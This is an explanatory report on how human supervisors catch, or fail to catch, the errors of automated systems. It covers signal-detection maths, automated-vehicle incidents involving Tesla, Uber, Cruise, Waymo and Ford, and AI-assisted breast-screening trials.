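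The car's design can make the last stage harder. In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026), 24 people supervised a simulated car that steered towards a motorcyclist without warning. In one arrangement, the person and the automation both applied force to the wheel. In the other, the automation released control when the person steered firmly enough, then gradually resumed it. Participants reported that resistance to their steering reduced their sense of control. A driver who responds in time may therefore still have to overcome the machine's steering.

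### The effect of rarity

A good machine rarely fails, so someone supervising it is looking for rare targets. The rule for β* shows how much this could matter even if the supervisor never tires. Take a supervisor with a d′ of 2 who considers misses and false alarms equally bad and sets the criterion perfectly. β* is then the number of correct machine outputs for each wrong one, and the hit and false-alarm rates are

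H = Φ(d′/2 − ln β*/d′)

F = Φ(−d′/2 − ln β*/d′)

The function Φ reverses z, turning a position on the bell curve back into a proportion. The formulas give these results for 10,000 machine outputs.

| Machine outputs that are wrong | Hit rate | Errors caught | Errors missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 84% | 4,207 | 793 | 793 |
| 10% | 46% | 461 | 539 | 161 |
| 1% | 10% | 10 | 90 | 5 |
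| 1%, with a miss 100 times as bad | 84% | 84 | 16 | About 1,580 |

The supervisor's ability to tell right outputs from wrong ones is the same in every row. If missing an error is as bad as intervening needlessly, and only 1% of outputs are wrong, the supervisor should almost always leave the machine alone. Fewer errors get through than with a worse machine, mostly because the machine makes fewer of them.

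If the supervisor treats a miss as about 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the hit rate goes back up to about 84%. That weighting may be reasonable when the danger is a trailer across the road, but it leads to about 19 false alarms for every error caught.

A supervisor who doesn't recognise that input is novel will also miss more errors. If the machine is wrong half the time on a stretch of novel scenes, a supervisor who treats misses and false alarms as equally bad would catch 84% of the errors there with a threshold set for that error rate, but only 10% with one set for a 1% error rate.

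Real supervisors do not make this calculation. They rarely know the machine's error rate, and seem to judge it from what they have seen the machine do. On the test track, 72% of drivers avoided the obstacle, far more than the 10% in the equal-cost example, presumably because they wanted to avoid a crash. But whether drivers avoided it depended heavily on trust. All 26 low-trust drivers did, compared with 25 of the 46 high-trust drivers. The low-trust drivers may have been better at judging the car, or just readier to intervene. The experiment cannot distinguish these explanations, because it did not measure how often drivers intervened when the car was about to do the right thing.

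Most experiments also make failures much more common than they are on the road. Wang and colleagues' drivers faced six failures in one session, and Lee and colleagues' drivers faced a real or potential hazard about once a minute. People take over faster the second time, so drivers in these studies were probably better prepared than someone whose car has driven well for months.

### Does the hazard startle the supervisor too?

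An event strange enough to make the machine fail might also startle or surprise the person who has to take over. In a silent failure, startle seems less likely than surprise, because no alarm sounds and an obstacle ahead often comes into view gradually. Startle is more likely when a car in front swerves at the last moment.

Pipkorn and colleagues provide direct evidence that drivers can be surprised by an obstacle and still respond well. They looked for the first change in a driver's expression, gaze or posture that suggested the driver had recognised something unexpected. This change came at about the same time in high-trust and low-trust drivers, yet every low-trust driver avoided the obstacle.

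Among the high-trust drivers, those who crashed tended to show surprise later than those who did not, although the difference was not significant after correction for multiple tests. An obstacle may not much surprise a driver who expects the car to brake. That driver is more surprised when the car keeps going, and by the time that is clear, there may be only a second or two left. However, one person coded all the videos, some of the reactions may have been curiosity, and the researchers did not separate startle from surprise.

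Other driving studies suggest that drivers respond more slowly to unexpected events. In the few studies that Zhang and colleagues found on the question, drivers who could anticipate a takeover request responded about half a second faster. He, DeGuzman and Donmez cite an experiment in which drivers steered more steadily after takeovers on a regular schedule than on an irregular one. *Prepared for the expected but unready for the unexpected* (Massironi, Petilli and colleagues, 2025) reports a driving simulation in which unmet expectations about distractions slowed braking but made lane-keeping more precise. These studies don't isolate surprise as the cause of slow takeovers, because a driver who expects to take over can also prepare.

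The larger claims about startle and surprise come mainly from aviation research. In the stall experiment described earlier, pilots took 2.1 seconds longer to respond when they did not expect the stall. It would be a mistake to add that delay to a driver's takeover time, partly because many drivers in takeover studies were already somewhat surprised, so some of the delay would be counted twice. The pilots also had to identify a confusing problem and follow a multi-step procedure, while a driver can often avoid a crash by braking hard. The aviation results are more relevant when the right response is unclear, as when the trailer blocks one lane and the driver does not know whether the other is free.

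Attentive drivers can cope well with simple emergencies. The obstacle on the test track was fully visible for only about 2.5 seconds, but the typical low-trust driver was steering 0.6 seconds after it came into full view. Most of the high-trust drivers also avoided it.

A driver and a machine can also fail together without a surprise, because the same conditions can leave both with too little time. Wang and colleagues' drivers were less likely to take over at night or when something initially hid the hazard. They had about 0.6 seconds less to spare at night than by day, and about 1.1 seconds less when the hazard was hidden than when it was visible. Darkness and parked cars can also limit a camera's view. The researchers scripted the machine's failures, so the experiment could not measure how often these conditions would make both fail.

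## What do automated vehicle incidents show about joint failure?

Nobody stages the machine's failures on public roads, so incidents there should show how people and machines fail together. Most of the detailed evidence comes from two American agencies. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates selected incidents in depth and determines their probable cause, but it can only make recommendations. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicles, collects crash reports and oversees recalls.

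In the best-documented cases, the machine typically misjudged the scene while the person wasn't watching or wasn't there. No investigation of these cases has clearly established that both saw the same thing and misread it in the same way. This is only weak evidence that shared misreadings are rare, because incident reports are poorly suited to revealing them.

### Drivers who were not watching

The crash most similar to the one involving the overturned trailer happened near Williston, Florida, in May 2016. A lorry turned left across a highway, putting its white trailer in the path of a Tesla running Autopilot. Autopilot steers and controls speed while the driver supervises. Neither the car nor the driver braked, and the car went under the trailer, killing the driver. Autopilot had not identified the trailer as an obstacle, and Tesla had designed the car's automatic braking mainly to respond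 to the rear ends of vehicles ahead, not the side of a vehicle crossing the road.

The Tesla driver probably didn't react to the white trailer because he wasn't looking. The car had no camera facing him, though, so the trailer's poor contrast against the bright sky may still have played a part. Tesla's first public explanation was that neither Autopilot nor the driver noticed the trailer against the sky, which would make it a shared perceptual error. But NHTSA estimated that the driver could have seen the trailer for at least seven seconds, during which the car covered about 230 metres at 74 mph (119 km/h). A driver who took 2.7 seconds to brake, the average in takeover experiments, would have needed about 160 metres to stop. The NTSB's final report, from 2017, found that the car had detected the driver's hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds of the 37 minutes he used Autopilot. It attributed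 his lack of reaction to inattention caused by overreliance on the automation, and also blamed the lorry driver for failing to give way.

In Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road at night, away from any crossing. According to the NTSB's 2019 report, the car detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but its software kept reclassifying her and never identified her as a pedestrian. Uber had not designed the software to account for people crossing outside marked crossings. The operator behind the wheel, whose job was to intervene, was looking at her phone until about a second before impact. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the woman or hit her less hard.

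The software misinterpreted its data on the woman, and the operator had not seen her. Inattention like this causes harm mainly by raising the supervisor's own error rate (e_H), not the error correlation (φ). If a supervisor looks away half the time, at moments unrelated to the machine's errors, they will miss at least half of those errors even though φ is zero. Choosing a machine whose perceptual errors complement a person's would not help much, because the difference matters only when the person is looking.

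A second automated system might have helped in Tempe. The Volvo had its own emergency braking system, which Uber had disabled while its software was driving. When Volvo simulated 20 variations of the crash, that system avoided the collision in 17.

The NTSB reported similar findings eight years later in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode*, which covers two crashes in San Antonio and Philadelphia in early 2024 that killed three people. In each, a Ford hit stationary vehicles at highway speed while using BlueCruise, which lets drivers take their hands off the wheel but requires them to watch the road. Collision Repair Mag reports that investigators found no braking or steering by either the driver or the system just before impact. According to WardsAuto, the NTSB concluded that overreliance on BlueCruise contributed to both crashes.

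Drivers can rely too much on automation even while watching the road. On the Volvo test track, 21 drivers crashed while looking at the obstacle, apparently because they expected the car to deal with it. A crash record with only speed, steering and braking would look the same whether the driver was on the phone, misread the stopped car or was waiting for the automation to brake. The NTSB has recommended requirements for recording crash data and better monitoring of drivers for distraction, which would make these causes easier to distinguish.

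### Errors with nobody at the wheel

In a driverless robotaxi, an automated driving system (ADS) does all the driving, with no supervisor on board. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. According to Cruise's recall report to NHTSA, the software then misclassified the collision as a side impact. It was programmed to pull over out of traffic after a side impact, so the car set off again with the woman underneath and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres).

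Pulling over is sensible after a minor scrape. Here the software applied that rule for familiar collisions to a very unusual one, and no person decided whether the car should move. Exponent, an engineering firm that reviewed the crash for Cruise, found that one of the car's cameras had the woman's lower legs in view throughout. A person watching those images might well have realised that the car should stay still, but the car would have had to wait for their answer. Because no person judged the scene before the car moved, there is no human misreading to compare with the software's.

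Several of Waymo's 2026 recalls involve less dramatic errors that the cars made with no driver to correct them. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes a fault in which a Waymo car on a faster road may detect a flooded lane and slow down without stopping. The car recognises the hazard but responds badly, much like a driver who sees a trailer and swerves without checking the next lane. Another NHTSA recall notice covers cars that could enter a closed freeway construction zone and keep driving at speed.

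*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports 11 more incidents involving closed lanes between 1 October and 9 November 2026, none of which caused a collision or injury. In one, three robotaxis drove into an active construction zone, a small example of copies of the same software making the same mistake. A day later, another robotaxi briefly drove onto the hard shoulder while trying to overtake police who were holding back traffic. After California banned Waymo from its freeways, the company suspended freeway driving nationwide and recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles.

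A second recall of the same vehicles dealt with cars that failed to stay stopped when police signalled by hand. Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* describes the problem as handling intersections that people are controlling manually. Police officers and traffic lanes are familiar objects, but these situations are unusual because a gesture or a row of cones has changed the normal rules. A system that labels every object correctly can therefore still do the wrong thing.

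### Austin: the car stopped and the person sent it on

On 12 January 2026, just before 8 a.m., a school bus stopped to collect students on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas. The street has no central divider, so drivers coming from either direction had to stop. The bus was flashing its red lights and had extended two stop arms on its left side, towards the oncoming lanes. It was daylight and the weather was clear.

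According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), which is based partly on video, an unoccupied Waymo car approached from the opposite direction and was the first vehicle to stop. Three other cars then drove past the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" to a remote assistance agent, a person who gives driverless vehicles information or advice from elsewhere. After a fourth car had passed, the agent, in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out, and the car behind it did the same. There was no collision.

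Oversight is usually meant to let a person catch an error that the machine has made with high confidence. Here the car correctly stopped and referred an uncertain case to a person, which is more than out-of-distribution detectors often do, but the person's answer led it to drive on too early. If the car had stayed stopped until the stop arms retracted, it would have obeyed the law without human help.

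Of the four possible outcomes for a person and a machine, this is closest to "only the machine right", and the agent's answer had the effect of a false override. The fit isn't perfect, because the car's software had not produced a firm answer for the agent to reject. Its confidence that there was a school bus with active signals was high enough to stop the car, but not high enough to keep it stopped when the agent disagreed. The incident seems to have required both the agent's wrong answer and a Waymo procedure that let one wrong answer set the car moving. If the procedure had kept the car stopped whenever the agent's answer conflicted with the software's detection, the agent's mistake would only have caused a delay.

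Nobody outside the investigation knows why the agent answered "No", and the possible reasons matter for how we classify the incident:

- The agent may have misread clear images, which would make this a plain human error.
- The images may have been late or poor, or have caught the lights between flashes. The agent presumably depended on the car's own cameras, so the same weak evidence could have caused both the car's doubt and the agent's mistake.
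- The prompt combined two questions, whether this was a school bus and whether its signals were active. "No" could have been an answer to either.
- Other cars were driving past the bus, which an agent might have taken as a sign that its signals were off.

If poor images were to blame, the agent was a much less independent check than an observer on the pavement would have been.

The other traffic also makes it hard to argue that a human driver would have prevented the violation. Six vehicles passed the bus, and five of them were ordinary passenger vehicles whose drivers could see it directly. Some may have overlooked the signals, while others may have noticed them and driven on anyway or misunderstood the law. Illegal passing is very common, and School Bus Fleet's *Senate Report* cites a 2025 survey that put the number of violations at about 39.3 million in a year. A remote agent doesn't have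 a commuter's reason to hurry, but ordinary people can still fail at this task.

### The same violation with a different cause

Waymo cars had been passing stopped school buses for months before the January incident, but the known cause in those earlier cases was quite different. NHTSA opened its investigation with *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), which describes a case in Atlanta on 22 September 2025. A Waymo car coming from a side street stopped for a bus, then drove around its front and along its left side while students were getting off.

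Waymo explained the fault behind these incidents in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars have features that keep them from blocking priority vehicles, such as buses. A software release in August 2025 changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. After that, the software sometimes classified a car that was yielding to a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on to clear the way. Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to this behaviour and updated every affected car between 5 and 17 November.

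In these cases the car had recognised that it should yield to the bus but misjudged the bus driver's intentions, so a remote agent confirming that it was a school bus would not necessarily have helped. The January incident came two months after the update and involved a wrong answer from a person, which a change to the car's predictions could not correct. From the roadside, both failures would have looked the same, with a robotaxi stopping for a school bus and then driving past it.

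We should be careful about how much the agent's answer explains, too. The car moved after the agent said "No", but the NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause, and another fault in the software could have contributed. The NTSB published its account on 3 March 2026 as preliminary, and it was still preliminary in September. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months. (Koopman is an engineer who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years.)

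NHTSA has since begun to examine whether Waymo's update worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that in November the agency opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles, after finding that most of the incidents it had identified came after the update. The agency will look for the causes of those later incidents, which could include the original fault, other software faults, or more mistakes by agents like the one in January. There is no public count of the later incidents that involved an agent, so we cannot tell whether the January case was typical.

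### A collision too quick for remote help

Eleven days after the Austin incident, another Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near a school in Santa Monica, California. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), also preliminary, she got out of a car in stopped traffic and ran or walked quickly into the road between that car and a large SUV in front of it. The Waymo car was coming the other way at 17 mph (27 km/h) in a 25 mph zone. It braked but still hit her, causing minor injuries.

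Children often cross the road outside schools, but a driver or a camera might have had very little warning of this one. The NTSB has not said when the car detected her or how it classified her, so we don't yet know whether its perception failed. It may have identified her correctly as soon as she came into view and still had too little room to stop.

At 17 mph, hard braking stops a car in about one second and 3.6 metres. In that second, a remote agent would have had to receive the video, notice the child, decide what to do and send an instruction back. The agent acted after the collision, calling the emergency services and later directing the car to the kerb. Even an agent who never misread an image could have done little more. Whether people and AI make the same perceptual errors is irrelevant in a case like this, because the agent had no time to affect the outcome.

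### Tesla crashes in poor visibility

Shared perceptual errors are most likely to be found in driver-supervised cars in glare, fog or dust, which can hide a hazard from both the driver and the cameras. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) examines nine crashes, one of them fatal, involving Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD). Despite its name, FSD requires the driver to supervise. It relies entirely on cameras and includes software that is supposed to detect when their view has worsened and warn the driver.

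In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, this software either failed to detect the poor visibility or gave no alert until just before impact. Tesla's records contained further crashes in similar conditions, and in each one FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. According to Tesla's analysis, a later update to the warning software might have made a difference in three of the nine cases. In March 2026 NHTSA upgraded its investigation of about 2.4 million vehicles to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage that can lead to a recall.

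The driver's job was to watch the road and intervene with or without an alert. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a July letter to Tesla, suggests that drivers may have failed to intervene for reasons other than poor visibility. The circumstances indicate that they may not have known that the conditions had impaired FSD, or that it was up to them to avoid the hazard. Such a driver might see the vehicle ahead clearly and still wait for the car to brake.

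These explanations imply different remedies. If the driver could see the hazard, the machine's failure and the driver's were separate, and an earlier alert might have prevented the crash. If neither could see it, an alert would help mainly by prompting the driver to slow down. Glare may affect a camera and an eye differently, since they sit in different places and don't adjust to bright light in the same way. To tell which explanation fits each of the nine crashes, investigators would have to know what was visible from the driver's seat and where the driver was looking.

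Under either explanation, crashes like these would raise φ, which reflects shared failures whatever their causes.

### What incident reports leave out

Errors that a supervisor catches mostly leave no public record. When a Tesla driver brakes for a vehicle that FSD has missed, the trip continues and nobody files a crash report. Crash reports can therefore make supervisors look less effective than they are. In the invented example of 10,000 road scenes, the supervisor corrected 268 machine errors and shared another 122. A regulator that heard only about the shared errors would see 122 supervisor failures and none of the 268 corrections.

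We cannot infer the correlation from the number of reports either. If the same two observers' errors had been unrelated, they would still have produced about 122 joint failures across 54,000 scenes. Someone who has 122 incident reports but does not know how many scenes there were cannot tell whether the supervisor caught 69% or 94% of the machine's errors.

We therefore need to know a vehicle's exposure, meaning how often it has met a particular hazard, but companies rarely disclose it. School Bus Fleet reports that Senator Edward Markey asked seven autonomous vehicle companies how often their remote operators intervene, and all seven refused to say. Without that number, we can't tell whether one wrong answer in Austin was one among a few hundred or one among millions. Miles driven are a poor substitute. When NHTSA opened its school bus investigation, Waymo's fleet was covering about two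 million miles a week, but most of those miles involved no stopped school bus.

Without exposure data, we also can't tell whether Waymo's cars handle school buses better than human drivers do. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* reports that Waymo believes its November 2025 update made its cars better than human drivers around school buses. Koopman's rough calculation was that Waymo's record was perhaps ten times worse than human drivers'. The two claims cover different periods, but to check either, we would need to know how many stopped buses the robotaxis and the human drivers encountered and how many they passed illegally.

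The number of reported incidents also depends on how they are detected. Koopman points out that the reports came mainly from Austin because its school buses have cameras that automatically record vehicles passing them. In Atlanta, the reports depended on someone seeing a robotaxi pass a bus. Austin's higher count is therefore poor evidence that the cars behaved worse there. A crash database would also omit the January incident, since nobody crashed. Rivers mentions Waymo's claim that its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, but a company could have such a record while its cars regularly passed school buses.

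Different organisations also count different things. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault that prompted its recall. *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), an email from NHTSA to Waymo, refers to 19 incidents documented by the Austin school district. *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) notes that NHTSA's latest filing lists eight citations from the district and keeps the total number of incidents confidential. Incidents, violations and citations are different things, so Waymo's statement that it has had no citations since March 2026 does not establish that there have been no incidents.

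The definition of a relevant crash varies. NHTSA's standing order on crash reporting covers crashes where automation was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before impact, while its letter to Tesla uses 15 seconds. A crash 20 seconds after the driver switched FSD off would count only under the first definition, although it might be a good example of a failed takeover.

Reports can also be incomplete. NHTSA believes that Tesla may have under-reported crashes in poor visibility because of limitations in how it stored and labelled its data. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two fatal crashes in which Teslas were stationary in live traffic lanes with driver assistance engaged, and reports that Tesla redacted the reasons. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA left out that its car had dragged the pedestrian, and Cruise later agreed to pay a $1.5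 million penalty for the omission. A researcher who relied on those reports would have classified the collision without knowing about the software's worst mistake.

### Records that would allow an estimate

To estimate φ, researchers need counts of all four combinations of right and wrong answers from the person and the machine, not just joint failures. That would require records like these.

| Record | What it would supply |
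|---|---|
| Video and sensor data from a random sample of driving, including uneventful trips | Exposure, and the cases that both get right |
| The software's labels, planned actions and alerts, saved before anyone intervenes | The machine's errors, including those a supervisor corrected |
| Judgements of the same scenes by people who haven't seen the software's output | People's unaided errors |
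| A later check of what was there and what the vehicle should have done | A standard for scoring both |
| Every remote assistance prompt, with the images sent, the answer and the delay | Agents' errors on the cases referred to them |

Errors are rare, so a random sample of driving scenes would have to be very large. Researchers could include extra scenes with closed lanes, school buses or poor visibility and reweight the results to match ordinary driving, as Strigini and colleagues recommend for breast screening. The sample would also need to include scenes the car did not refer to a person, since those contain its confident errors.

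Takeovers are harder to score. If a driver brakes, the car might have been about to hit something or about to brake by itself. Investigators would have to simulate what the software would have done without the driver, and some interventions would probably turn out to be unnecessary. If a driver doesn't intervene, video of the driver could help show whether they failed to look or looked and did nothing.

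NHTSA's letter to Tesla is a useful model for part of this. In it, the agency asks for monthly mileage in each driving mode. For each relevant crash, it also asks for the number and type of visibility alerts, the time between the last alert and the crash, video, a recreation of what the car's display would have shown, and the software's planned path. If companies kept the same records for takeovers and for a sample of uneventful trips, researchers could begin to estimate how much human and AI errors overlap. They would still have to measure separately whether a supervisor who recognises a hazard acts in time.

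### Classifying the cases

In the table, an "absent" supervisor was not paying attention or was not in a position to judge the machine's decision. Some classifications are tentative, and the last column gives evidence that could change them.

| Incident | Best classification | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Williston, 2016 | Machine error with an absent supervisor | Evidence that the driver looked at the trailer and didn't see it |
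| Tempe, 2018 | Machine error with an absent supervisor | Little, since video showed where the operator was looking |
| Cruise, San Francisco, 2023 | Machine error with an absent supervisor | Evidence that a remote agent could have stopped the car moving off |
| Ford BlueCruise, San Antonio and Philadelphia, 2024 | Machine error with an absent supervisor | Evidence that either driver was watching and misread the scene |
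| Tesla FSD in poor visibility, nine crashes | Possible shared perceptual error, but unproven | Evidence that drivers could see the hazard and expected the car to respond |
| Waymo and school buses, autumn 2025 | Machine error with an absent supervisor | Evidence that agents approved some of the manoeuvres |
| Waymo and school bus, Austin, 12 January 2026 | Human error after correct machine caution | Evidence that poor images misled the agent, or that another software fault moved the car |
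| Waymo and child, Santa Monica, 23 January 2026 | No time to intervene | Evidence that the child was visible much earlier |
| Waymo and closed freeway lanes, autumn 2026 | Machine error with an absent supervisor | Evidence that cars asked for help and received wrong answers |

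## Which arrangements help a supervisor catch what the machine misses?

In most of those incidents, nobody could judge what the machine was doing, so a more perceptive supervisor would have changed little. A useful arrangement has to get the right cases to a person in time without worsening their judgement. We can compare arrangements by catch rate, false overrides and the time they take. Few studies report all three, and an arrangement that does well on one can do badly on another.

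### Sending the right cases to a person

The simplest routing refers a case to a person whenever the machine's confidence is low. Health Imaging's *AI/radiologist combo improves breast cancer detection, decreases workloads* describes an early such system for mammograms. According to AuntMinnie's *Radiologists and AI*, the combination found 89.8% of cancers in a test on past scans, compared with 87.2% for the average radiologist and 84.6% for the AI alone. It also raised fewer false alarms than either.

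Low confidence shows only that the machine is struggling, and the person may be struggling too. In learning to defer, which Madras, Pitassi and Zemel proposed in 2018, developers train a model to allocate cases using people's past answers as well as the machine's. The model pays a penalty if it keeps a case that the machine gets wrong, or hands over a case that the person gets wrong. Handing over also costs a fixed amount, c, for the person's time. The best policy is to hand over case x when

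P(person right on x) − c > P(machine right on x)

The difference matters in the invented set of 10,000 road scenes. In one version, half of the 1,000 novel scenes resembled the trailer and were easy for people but hard for the machine. The other half were dim and grainy, and were easy for the machine but hard for people. The table assumes that the supervisor's answer is final for every scene they receive.

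| Scenes sent to the supervisor | Number sent | Catch rate | False overrides | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0% | 0 | 390 |
| All novel scenes | 1,000 | 69% | 368 | 490 |
| Trailer-like scenes | 500 | 67% | 11 | 140 |
| Trailer-like scenes, except 100 confident errors | 400 | 43% | 11 | 235 |

Sending the supervisor every novel scene gives the highest catch rate, but false overrides make the team perform worse than the machine alone. Sending only the trailer-like scenes catches nearly as many errors with half the work. In the last row, the machine mislabels 100 of those scenes as ordinary road signs, all with high confidence.

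A deferral model misses those 100 errors because it usually relies on the machine's own features or confidence scores. If these make the trailer look like a routine road sign, the model has no basis for referring it. More training may not help with novel input, since developers have few examples of how well people or the machine do on it.

Dvijotham and colleagues brought the idea closer to clinical use in 2023 with a system called CoDoC. It uses an AI's past scores, doctors' decisions and the true diagnoses to learn which scores to trust and which cases to pass to a doctor. In a simulation on past British mammograms, it produced 25% fewer false positives than double reading (two people reading each scan) without missing more cancers, and cut clinicians' workload by 66%. But if the AI gave a cancer a reassuring score, the scan would still not reach a doctor.

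### Routing in current breast screening

The strongest evidence on routing now comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial of nearly 106,000 women. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* describes its routing rule. An AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The AI also helped radiologists detect suspicious areas. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) compared women randomly assigned to this arrangement or to double reading of every scan. Interval cancers are those that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last round.

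| | AI-supported reading | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The arrangement also reduced radiologists' reading workload by 44%, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*. The difference in interval cancers could be due to chance, but the trial showed that the new arrangement was not worse by more than the agreed margin of 20%. Because the trial tested routing and detection support together, we cannot tell how much each contributed. The figures also cover the whole arrangement, so they do not measure how often radiologists caught cancers that the AI missed.

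MASAI's result is better than the average across pooled studies. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) pooled 13 studies covering 1.03 million screens. Reading with AI found about as many cancers as double reading (a ratio of 1.01) and recalled about as many women (a ratio of 1.00).

Improving the AI may do little for the cancers it fails to send to a second reader. *Performance across different versions* reports that a newer version of one model gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1%, but to 44.5% of interval cancers, compared with 45.0% for the older version. The update therefore helped with cancers that readers had already found but not with those they had missed. Under MASAI's rule, more than half of these interval cancers would have had only one reader, although some were probably not visible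 on the scan.

Programmes could save more time by letting the AI clear low-risk scans on its own. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) discusses a Norwegian study of 30,724 past examinations. Sending radiologists only the scans that the AI rated as high-risk could have cut human reading by about 70% while missing 2.7% of the cancers that screening had found. Radiologists would have caught none of those missed cancers, because they would not have read the scans.

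AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* covers a Spanish study of a similar arrangement with 31,301 women. Radiologists' workload fell by 63.6%, and cancers found rose from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000 women. But recalls rose by 14.8%, and the study could not show that the recall rate was acceptably close to that of standard reading.

England is being more cautious. In November 2026 it launched a £10 million trial that will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). Zhang (2026) reports for the news agency Xinhua that at least one radiologist will still read every scan.

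### Judging first

In the older British experiments, readers found fewer cancers when a computer had marked nothing. Asking people to commit to an answer before they see the machine's should prevent this. It cannot stop the same cases from being hard for both the person and the machine, but it produces the paired answers needed to calculate φ.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three ways of making people think before accepting an AI's advice in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). These designs reduced people's reliance on wrong advice, but people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most. An organisation that chooses an interface based on staff preference could therefore pick a less effective one.

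In one breast screening arrangement, the AI can only add cases for group discussion. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes the ScreenTrustCAD study, in which two radiologists read each scan without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's score passed a set level, the scan went to group discussion even if neither radiologist had selected it. This arrangement did better than conventional reading.

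The GEMINI study, *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, gives a better idea of how much time extra review takes. An AI flagged 1,345 scans (12.4%) for an additional human review. Senior readers recalled 55 of these women and found 11 more cancers. About 90% of the reviews took no longer than a routine reading, which averages 59 seconds, so each extra cancer took very roughly two hours of reading to find. A stricter threshold would have flagged only 896 scans and still led to 10 of the 11 cancers.

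Readers dismissed more than half of the flagged scans after looking at each woman's earlier mammograms, which the AI had not considered. A person's check is more valuable when they have evidence the AI lacks. Some of the dismissed flags may still have been correct, and only later diagnoses would show how many.

### Stopping or asking someone else when they disagree

A vehicle may be able to stop safely when a person and a machine disagree, but a breast screening programme still has to decide whether to recall a woman, and many programmes therefore send disagreements to a panel. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, tested how such panels work when an AI replaces one of the two readers.

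*Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning* (Xi and Golden, 2026) describes a study that used past scans from 45,602 women. Of these cases, 8,732 needed a panel's decision under local rules. Twenty-two qualified readers, working in pairs, saw either the opinions of two people or those of one person and the AI, with highlights on the areas the AI found suspicious. The researchers knew from 39 months of follow-up which women had developed cancer. The arrangement with AI was no worse than two human readers, within the study's margin, on cancers found or on false alarms. It would have cut readers' time by 36–44%.

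However, the panels also overruled the AI on 93 cancers that it had correctly flagged. The original screening had missed most of these cancers and doctors found them later, so these were the cases where the AI could have helped most. The panels did remove many false alarms, as intended.

A companion study suggests how many more cancers screening might find with a better way of settling disagreements. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* estimates that replacing one reader with the AI would raise the number of cancers found from about 8.6 to 10.2 per 1,000 women, but no panel judged the AI's output in that calculation. The two studies used different sets of women, so the gap between their results is only a rough guide to how many cancers the panels missed. The replacement would also increase panel readings by 60%, although total reading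 time would fall by 32%. However, two human readers found 40 cancers that a human and the AI missed, 35 of them high-risk.

Xi and Golden suggest building trust and making the AI's results easier to explain. That might save some of the 93, but persuasive explanations can also lead people to accept wrong answers. Telling panels how often the AI has turned out to be right in similar disagreements may be better, because they need this information to set their criterion.

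### Asking remote staff neutral questions

The question in Austin, whether there was "a school bus with active signals", combined two questions and named the software's candidate answer. A neutral version would ask the agent what the vehicle ahead was, then what its lights and stop arms were doing, and would allow "I can't tell" as an answer. If the agent answered "school bus" but was unsure about the lights, the car could stay where it was.

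There seems to be no published test of whether this works for remote assistance. The closest evidence is Benk and Miller's finding that a recommendation lowered people's criterion without changing their d′. Removing a suggestion may likewise change how readily agents say "yes" without making them better at reading the image. Splitting the question should still help, because it shows which part an agent doubts. The main drawback is that two questions take longer to answer than one while the car is blocking traffic.

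A company could test this cheaply by replaying old scenes with known answers and assigning the wording at random. To measure the catch rate, it would need to include scenes where the software was wrong as well as ones where it was right.

### Planting failures

Airports already test baggage screeners with software called threat image projection, which inserts pictures of weapons or bombs into X-rays of passengers' bags, then notifies the screener that the threat was artificial. Planting errors in a machine's output could similarly measure what share of its errors a supervisor catches, and might also raise that share because the supervisor would encounter errors more often.

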